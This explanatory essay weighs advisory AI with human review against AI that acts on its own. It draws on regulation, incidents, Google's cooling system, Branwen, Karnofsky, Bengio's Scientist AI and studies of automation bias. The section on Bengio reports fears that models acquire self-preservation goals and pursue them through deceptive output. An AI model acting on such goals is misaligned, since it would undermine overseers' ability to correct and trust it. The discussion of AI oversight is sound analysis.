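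Under Article 14's oversight requirement, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act thus treats advice as needing particular care. However, awareness of automation bias doesn't free a reviewer from it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

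Systems on the high-risk list qualify for an exception if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not.

A 2016 US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rest as devices. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images cannot meet them, so a tool that only marks suspect regions on brain scans is still a device.

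For software that does not handle images or similar signals, much depends on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the agency now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list. But according to The National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible. In an emergency, a clinician may have no time to read the sources behind a drug warning, even if she could check the same sources when she had more time.

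The FDA's criterion concerns what the software is intended to let the clinician do, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what lenders actually did. A tool with excellent citations could meet the FDA's criterion even if nobody read them. If the tool processed Europeans' personal data and its users almost always followed its advice, its output might count as a decision under the CJEU's reasoning. The two rules serve different purposes, and neither requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

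### Harm from reading alone

Some harm occurs before there is any advice to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) counts access to data as a form of authority, alongside the right to act. In the outage at the online shop, the AI reads server logs, which may contain customers' addresses or a password that a programmer recorded by mistake. If the tool sends the logs to another company's AI model without permission, or quotes the password in a chat channel that two hundred employees can read, the disclosure happens before the engineer reads the advice.

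Rejecting the diagnosis does not make the information secret again. The firm can change an exposed password, but it cannot make someone forget a customer's medical history. Read-only access limits only what a system can alter, so the firm also has to restrict which data the system reads and where its output goes to limit what it can reveal.

### Two errors that people passed

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The consultancy Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research papers that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee and that the department had published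 a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Invented references are a typical mistake of language models, though Deloitte did not confirm at the time that the software had produced these. The known harms were mainly financial loss, rework and embarrassment.

Green recounts how Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly incorrect. The arrest was the first known in the United States to result from faulty facial recognition. The software could not arrest anyone, and the officers were free to ignore the match. Afterwards, the companies that produced the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his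 commanding officer.

Green assigns more of the responsibility to the police leadership and the vendors, who had chosen a system with low accuracy on Black faces for a city with a large Black population. The police chief put the system's error rate at 96%. If the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct advice, checked 100 matches of which 96 were wrong, she would accept about 38 wrong matches and 4 correct ones. About nine out of ten matches she approved would point to the wrong person. She would need to catch more than 96% of the errors for most of her approved matches to be correct. Police officers may fall well short of that rate. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

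### When errors cost only corrections

The two cases help to show when the usual defence of advisory systems is true, meaning that a passed error costs no more than a caught one. The cost of a passed error, H in the cost formula, can stay that low only under four conditions:

1. Somebody will notice the error. It need not be the reviewer, but if nobody does, people will go on relying on it.
2. This will happen before an irreversible step, because a correction cannot undo such a step.
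3. The person who notices is able to correct the error or have it corrected. A Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides could not.
4. The cost does not fall on a third party. A firm that calculates H from its own lost hours leaves out what happens to the applicant or the suspect, so H may look small when the harm is large.

| Condition | Deloitte's report | The arrest in Detroit |
|---|---|---|
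| Somebody notices | Yes, an outside academic | Not the police, until too late |
| Before an irreversible step | Apparently, since the recommendations did not depend on the false references | No, the police had already arrested him |
| Someone able to correct it | Yes, Deloitte and the department, once Rudge had made the problem public | The officers could have stopped the arrest but did not see the error, and the suspect had no power to stop it |
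| No cost to a third party | Largely, as Deloitte and the department bore most of it | No, the arrested man bore it |

The Detroit case fails the test. Deloitte's report passes only in hindsight, because the test is whether somebody *will* notice the mistake, and neither Deloitte nor the department noticed before publication. Luckily, an academic who knew the field read the report. If the department had toughened its penalties because of the invented court quotation, the mistake would have harmed welfare recipients, and the case would have failed too.

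Even in the outage case, a wrong diagnosis does permanent harm, strictly speaking, because the shop never recovers the sales it loses. But in this case most of the loss falls on the firm that chose the tool, so the firm can weigh it against the time the tool saves.

### What the objections leave standing

Supporters of starting with advice can reply that these objections limit where their approach works but don't refute it. If the engineer approves everything, the firm suffers the same errors as if the system acted alone, and also pays for her time. Advice that people follow blindly is therefore no more dangerous than automatic action, and the man in Detroit would have been no safer if the software had ordered his arrest directly. The objections give no reason to skip the advisory stage and let a system act at once.

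Green would answer that this is the wrong comparison. For a court or a police force, the alternative to software with a human reviewer may be no software at all, and the promise of a reviewer may be what gets the software approved. The supporters' reply is a good argument against letting the system act today, but it doesn't address whether the agency should use the system at all.

Going without advice can also do harm. The AI tool in Nairobi's clinics fails the four-part test because its errors can harm patients, but experts rated the clinicians' decisions as better with the tool. An advisory system that fails the test therefore need not be banned. However, the clinic cannot defend its tool by saying that mistakes do little harm, and it should demand the kind of evidence it would want from a system that acts. Pan's argument remains strong where engineers test a diagnosis on a copy of the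 service before they change the live one, and where the tool reads no data that it shouldn't.

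## Whether a system should stay advisory

A firm that starts with an advisory system must decide when, if ever, to let the system act. Engineers at Google and the essayist Gwern Branwen expect the advisory stage to be short, because a person who must carry out every step soon becomes the slowest part of the work. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have argued for AI that informs people and does not act, though neither says it should never act. Government cybersecurity agencies take a middle position on AI in industrial plants.

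### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended how to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators vetted its recommendations and carried them out by hand. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly.

The operators had learned from the advice, for example, to spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao attribute the end of the advisory stage to this work, not to the system having passed a test, and they don't report how many recommendations were wrong or how often operators rejected one.

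Under direct control, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. An operator who needed five minutes to vet and carry out each of these 288 daily decisions would have to work 24 hours a day.

Direct control came with eight safeguards. Before anything changes, the AI discards actions in which it has little confidence. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits. While the AI is in control, Google monitors it continuously for violations and keeps the cloud software in constant contact with the plant. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state.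 Conventional control rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and the baseline is cooling before AI control, not the advisory system. We can't tell from them how much of the gain came from removing the manual step, especially because the training data grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million in the same period.

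One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. Successes like this are awkward for human review because an expert may well reject an unfamiliar recommendation even when it is right.

### More output than people can review

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that engineers cannot review code line by line once AI multiplies its volume by four to ten, and that those who try will tire and approve changes without really reading them. The reviewer in the earlier example spends two minutes on each recommendation. With the same working hours, she would have thirty seconds at four times the volume and twelve at ten times. Google could hire more reviewers, but it wants to hold the cost of operations steady while development speeds up fourfold.

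Under one proposal, engineers would review designs, intentions and policies before an AI writes the code. A second AI, isolated from the first, would then define the tests, so that one model's misunderstanding does not affect both the code and the tests.

For live services, they put a control program between the AI and the machinery. It does a trial run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions under way that might conflict. If the risk looks too high at that moment, the program stops an action the AI could normally take alone and sends it to an engineer for approval. This fits their view of routine human approval as a brief step.

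Papapanagiotou and colleagues also argue that artificially preserving manual intervention skills is "counterproductive" when those skills cannot scale. They expect engineers to become architects of AI safety who set limits, select test cases and govern the agents.

That is the weakest part of their argument. Google's main agent, AI Operator, hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause or when the case lies outside its safe limits. Those are likely to be the hardest incidents, and the engineer would face them with less practice than engineers have today. She receives the agent's full investigation, but that investigation has just failed. Google also gives engineers a "red button" that halts all agents during a catastrophic outage, but somebody still has to repair the service afterward. Google still requires a person's approval for critical operations.

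### Competition between tools and agents

Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that competition will lead people to replace "tool AIs", which only supply information, with "agent AIs", which act on it, even where people would like to keep systems advisory.

His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay in each decision can at most double its speed by using faster machines. In the outage at the online shop, suppose the AI takes two minutes to diagnose the fault and the engineer takes eighteen to check the diagnosis and make the repair. An instant, perfect diagnosis would save only two of the twenty minutes,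 while removing the engineer would save eighteen. A firm might accept a somewhat less accurate agent to save those eighteen minutes.

Branwen adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a team can soon tell whether its human member helps, while a hospital or an employer often can't.

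Branwen also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For example, an agent can restart one server to find out whether that clears a fault, whereas a read-only system has to estimate the answer from old logs. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so he reasons that it should perform at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

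This explains why firms will want agents, but not whether everyone affected will be better off. Branwen himself mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of how losses can mount before anyone understands the problem when firms leave people out to gain speed. He concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the adoption of agents. A law could also reduce the competitive pressure to use them, because if every trading firm had to wait for a person, none would lose ground to its rivals by waiting.

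### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky defended tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that wanted to make future superintelligent machines safe by giving them the right goals. His example of a safer alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent may make the same calculation of which action would best serve some purpose. The tool displays that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out.

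Karnofsky wanted AI systems to advise rather than act because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback to correct them along the way. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if developers set a superintelligent agent loose, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its goals and found no flaw. The figure is his own judgment, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for it. With a tool that only advises, people can inspect the reasoning and experiment before acting on the advice.

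Karnofsky's proposal allowed some human review to end eventually. A tool that needs more data can request it, and people could drop particular reviews of such requests once it was clear that these steps worked as intended. This resembles Pan's ladder, but it covers only data collection.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a reasonable answer to reckless developers, but the pressure Branwen describes also comes from ordinary customers, who would rather have a car that drives them home than one that gives them good directions.

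Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, because such a tool has no goals that deception would serve. Bengio is less sure that this is true of AI trained by current methods.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name intelligence, the means to act, and goals as the three ingredients of dangerous agency. They argue that removing any one would prevent most ways people could lose control of an AI. Read-only access restricts the means to act, but a system with its own goals might still pursue them through what it tells people. Bengio and colleagues fear that current models acquire such goals, including self-preservation, by imitating human writing and learning to produce whatever earns a reward.

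They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and very limited means to act. It forms theories that explain its data, and its only output is the probability that a statement is true. Its developers would train it on a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. They would also have it treat what people write as evidence rather than fact. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company claims that its product is safe, and the system records only that the company said so.

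Here too, the ban on action applies to one component and need not apply to the whole system. The 2025 paper already proposes the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would do harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described the approach as a possible path towards safe agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, place any agency the system needs in separate code that people can audit. This code may use the predictor's output only if

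logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≤ α

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)] and α is the threshold. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would let it through. People choose the threshold in advance and don't judge each case. Once code acts on these estimates, the combined system is no longer advisory.

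The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. The proof does not cover misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Even with a predictor trained this way, the engineer in the outage would still have to check whether the diagnosis was right. The paper sets requirements for preparing the training data but does not supply a finished method.

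According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt it would be as sound in practice, and some think it could arrive too late to matter.

### AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies from the US and allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems.

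The agencies ask for different amounts of human control depending on what the AI does:

- If it only makes recommendations, operators can put these through the procedure they already use to approve changes.
- If it controls equipment, the owner should limit how much it does without a person in the loop. Where the AI changes the control logic itself, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger a human decision.
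- Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

They give two main reasons for limiting AI control. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and AI may be too slow for equipment that needs a response within a strict time limit. Branwen's argument assumes that the person causes the delay, but in some control systems the AI would.

The agencies also want plants to send data out to a separate AI system, so that the AI doesn't need a standing connection into the plant. If an AI in the cloud can reach into the plant's network to collect readings, an intruder who takes over the AI may be able to use the same route, and could try to get around any read-only restriction. The agencies recommend one-way transfers for data that has to go to a business network, because they give an intruder no route back in. This protects the machinery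 but not the data, which an attacker could use to plan an attack.

One example is a read-only system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Operators see its forecasts on a dashboard, a statistical check flags unusual ones, and a log records every input and output.

Google's cooling system has some of the protections the agencies want. It stays within local limits and can fall back on conventional control. But its cloud software sends instructions into the data centre, so it needs the kind of standing connection the agencies prefer to avoid. The agencies don't forbid AI control, and they list small models inside local controllers among the current and potential uses.

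They disagree with Google about manual skill. They think taking part in decisions keeps operators in training, which is critical in an emergency. They want staff to be able to check the AI against other sensors or what they can see and hear, and to keep running the plant if the AI fails. Differences in equipment may partly explain the disagreement, since Google can often move traffic away from a faulty group of machines, while a town may have only one wastewater plant.

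### The cost of waiting

The dispute comes down to whether waiting for a person costs more than the harm she prevents, and whether technical limits could prevent that harm without her. The earlier cost formula can include the wait. Compared with letting the system act alone, human review pays if

e × c × (H − R) > r + D + (1 − e) × f × F

The letters mean what they did before, except that H is now the harm from any wrong action. r covers only the review itself, and D is the value lost while the action waits. In the earlier example, with D at zero, review was worthwhile once a wrong action wasted a little over an hour and a half. If D is ten minutes, a wrong action must waste about seven hours before review is worthwhile.

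Technical limits make review even harder to justify. Suppose software blocks four out of five wrong actions before they reach the reviewer, lets all the good ones through, and leaves her catch rate at 60%. With the same ten-minute wait, review now saves time overall only if a wrong action wastes more than about 33 hours. But her catch rate might not stay at 60%, because the remaining errors are the ones the software's rules don't cover.

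**Speed.** In the agencies' example of a firm that wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure, a day of human review does little harm. In high-frequency trading, a one-second pause may make a trade worthless. But if people don't have time to approve an action, they may not have time to stop a wrong one either, so the limits have to be in place beforehand.

Reviewing ten times as many actions takes ten times as long, but at the same error rate those actions also contain ten times as many errors. A reviewer can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, but this doesn't prevent the errors outside the sample.

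Errors are harder to undo when there are many changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes follow a faulty one, rolling back to the last good version may also remove security fixes, so they recommend switches that turn off a single feature instead. Risk can also change by the hour. Diverting traffic from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the rest of the region is at full load.

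| Task | Cost of waiting | Volume | Can people undo a mistake? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting cooling | Small each time, but it adds up | 288 decisions a day | Usually, if they act in time | Direct control within set limits |
| Rolling back a release during an outage | Lost sales every minute | Low | Usually, but less easily after many later changes | Advice or approval at first, automatic action in well-tested cases |
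| Replacing a generator part on a 30-day forecast | Very small | Low | They can't recover the cost of replacing it too early | Advice |
| Rejecting job applicants | Small | Can be high | Only if somebody notices | Advice, with checks on applicants the system left out |

Technical limits work best where people can define the harm in advance and measure it, as with a server room that gets too hot. They help much less when a diagnosis is plausible but wrong. In the outage at the shop, rolling back the harmless release could pass all three of Google's checks and still leave payments failing: the trial run succeeds, an incident is open, and no other action conflicts with the rollback. With job applicants, no sensor can show that the system has rejected the wrong person.

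The formula helps little with the systems that worry Karnofsky and Bengio most, because nobody knows how likely a superintelligent agent is to go wrong, and the harm could include human extinction. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for this reason. Google's success with cooling is weak evidence about how such an agent would behave. Fears about superintelligence are also a poor reason to keep a cooling controller advisory, since the 2025 paper lists narrow knowledge as one way to make an agent less dangerous. The two sides disagree most about agents such as AI Operator, which combine a general-purpose language model with authority to change live systems.

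## How often reviewers catch wrong advice

To measure how often reviewers catch wrong advice, researchers must know which advice was wrong. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on tasks with known right answers. In some, the AI makes its own mistakes, and in others the researchers plant errors.

### Physicians with a cited answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The errors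 were CORA's own mistakes rather than ones the researchers had planted, and the study invitation didn't mention that there would be any.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. Chanda and colleagues also wanted to know how the physicians treated good and bad advice, so they used two measures of reliance, which cover only cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

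- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched in 110 of 171 such cases, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians did so in 31 of 48 such cases, or 64.6%.

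A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians clearly did neither, though 48 cases is a small sample, and the second figure's 95% confidence interval is 51% to 78%.

Relative self-reliance is not a catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the measure leaves out the 44 in which the physician had started with a wrong answer too. None of those 44 ended with a right answer. The counts in the study yield this breakdown:

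| | Cases | Physician right at first | Physician right after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer only a third of the time, less often than before they saw its advice. Their average still rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If its right and wrong answers had each kept the same effect on the physicians, CORA could have been wrong nearly half the time before their average fell below their unaided score. A rise in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that reviewers catch errors.

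The catch rate is between 34% and 82%. We can't narrow it further from these counts because in the 44 cases where both CORA and the physician were wrong, the physician may have rejected CORA's answer for a different wrong one. The 60% catch rate used in the earlier examples falls within this range. The false rejection rate is about 10%, since physicians settled on another answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right.

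### When the citation seems to fit

Pan's argument for read-only advice relies on citations that an engineer can verify quickly. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians' reliance on CORA varied greatly with what they thought of its citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: she switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
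| Physician right, CORA wrong: she kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it, but those who thought they saw support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Trusting an answer that seemed to have support was generally sensible. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But apparent support was so common that 11 of the 24 wrong answers also had it.

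Chanda and colleagues suspect that the most misleading citations are about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that settles the question. In the online shop's outage, a link to the record of the 1:55 release would be such a citation.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Also, no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

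### The pathologists' 7%

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which sounds reassuring compared with these results. The 28 participants, all pathology experts and nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

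In 560 assisted assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold for the DNA test 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse. Their estimates still came closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The 7% is 38 errors divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The error that Rosbach and colleagues were counting, giving up a right answer for wrong advice, could not have happened in those assessments. Chanda's physicians gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, or 35%. Divided by all 736 cases, as Rosbach and colleagues would do it, the rate is 2.3%, by which the physicians did better than the pathologists. A fair comparison would need the number of cases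 in which a pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The choice of denominator matters even more when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the wrong predictions. The 0.2% figure helps a hospital estimate how many patients will be affected, but the 10% figure is more useful for judging how well its reviewers catch wrong advice.

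The AI may not have caused all 38 of the pathologists' harmful changes. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, could give one answer above 25% and one below it without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI advice. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 each. But the estimates in those cases were less accurate under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4.

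### Planted errors on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which the researchers planted the errors themselves. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

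Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. That group had only five people, while the others had 11 each.

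These drops are startling, but they don't directly measure how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions. A radiologist who recognised a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category still counted as incorrect, so the catch rate may have been higher than the accuracy rate. The baseline for each drop is also accuracy with correct suggestions, not accuracy without any, so part of the drop could come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

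In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

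Both experiments suggest that experience helps, but some older evidence suggests the opposite. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites Povyakalo and colleagues' study of computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspect areas on an image. The software raised the detection rate of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. An expert would usually have found the problem without a prompt, so correct prompts help her less and bad ones can do more harm.

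A false all-clear can do as much damage as a false alarm. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the reviewers were language models auditing code and false assurances misled them.

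Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary effect of getting bad advice from a source that seems competent. Roy and colleagues also recount an experiment by Gaube and others in which clinicians received wrong advice, some labelled as coming from an AI and some from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

### A randomised trial with ChatGPT

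*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians recruited from hospitals and other medical institutions in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

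Three physicians who didn't know which group was which scored the participants' reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm beyond their own cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong. The effect on those who read the advice may be larger, because not all participants did. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

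Like the mammography experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better on their own.

### Code review and general questions

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with a language model's review beside it. The model's reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident.

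The researchers measured how many problems the developers found in the code, not how many of the model's comments they rightly rejected, so the result isn't a catch rate. It is relevant to errors of omission. A developer who works through six small flaws on the model's list may feel she has reviewed the code thoroughly, even though it still contains a serious flaw that the model missed.

The same work mentions an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but they also complained of faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones, and the requests took longer to close on average. The developers evidently recognised some bad advice, but it is unknown how much they missed.

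Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any answer, and a reviewer should neither accept the advice nor replace it with another answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. When they had access to AI advice, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. They also gave wrong answers more often and were more confident in them. In the first minutes of an outage, "we don't know yet" may be the most accurate thing an engineer can say, and it keeps people looking for the cause.

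### The results side by side

The last column of the table is not a ranking, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Participants and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians, skin questions | 12.5%, the AI's own errors | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 64.6% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, tumour cell estimates | Substantial detection errors on about half the images, the AI's own | Harmful changes as a share of all assessments | 7% |
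| Lung pathology trial | Pathologists, lung tissue | 2.3%, the AI's own errors | Harmful adoptions as a share of wrong predictions | 10% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 30% after the first ten, planted | Correct ratings with right and with wrong suggestions | 79.7% and 19.8% (inexperienced), 82.3% and 45.5% (very experienced) |
| Trial with AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians, written cases | 50% in one group, planted | Diagnostic score with error-free and with flawed advice | 84.9% and 73.3% |
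| "I don't know" experiments | General questions | Most of it | Willingness to say "I don't know" | Nearly eliminated |

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having if she and the AI do better together than either would alone.

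Later medical trials haven't overturned this. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested an AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians improved either way, but again didn't clearly beat the AI.

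Bokov and colleagues also cite 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several kinds of diagnostic task. The size of the benefit varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

In Chanda's experiment, the physicians alone gave 215 wrong answers, CORA alone gave 92, and the physicians with CORA's help gave 128. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but added 67 of their own by rejecting right answers. A clinic that cared only about the number of errors would have done better to use CORA's answers without review.

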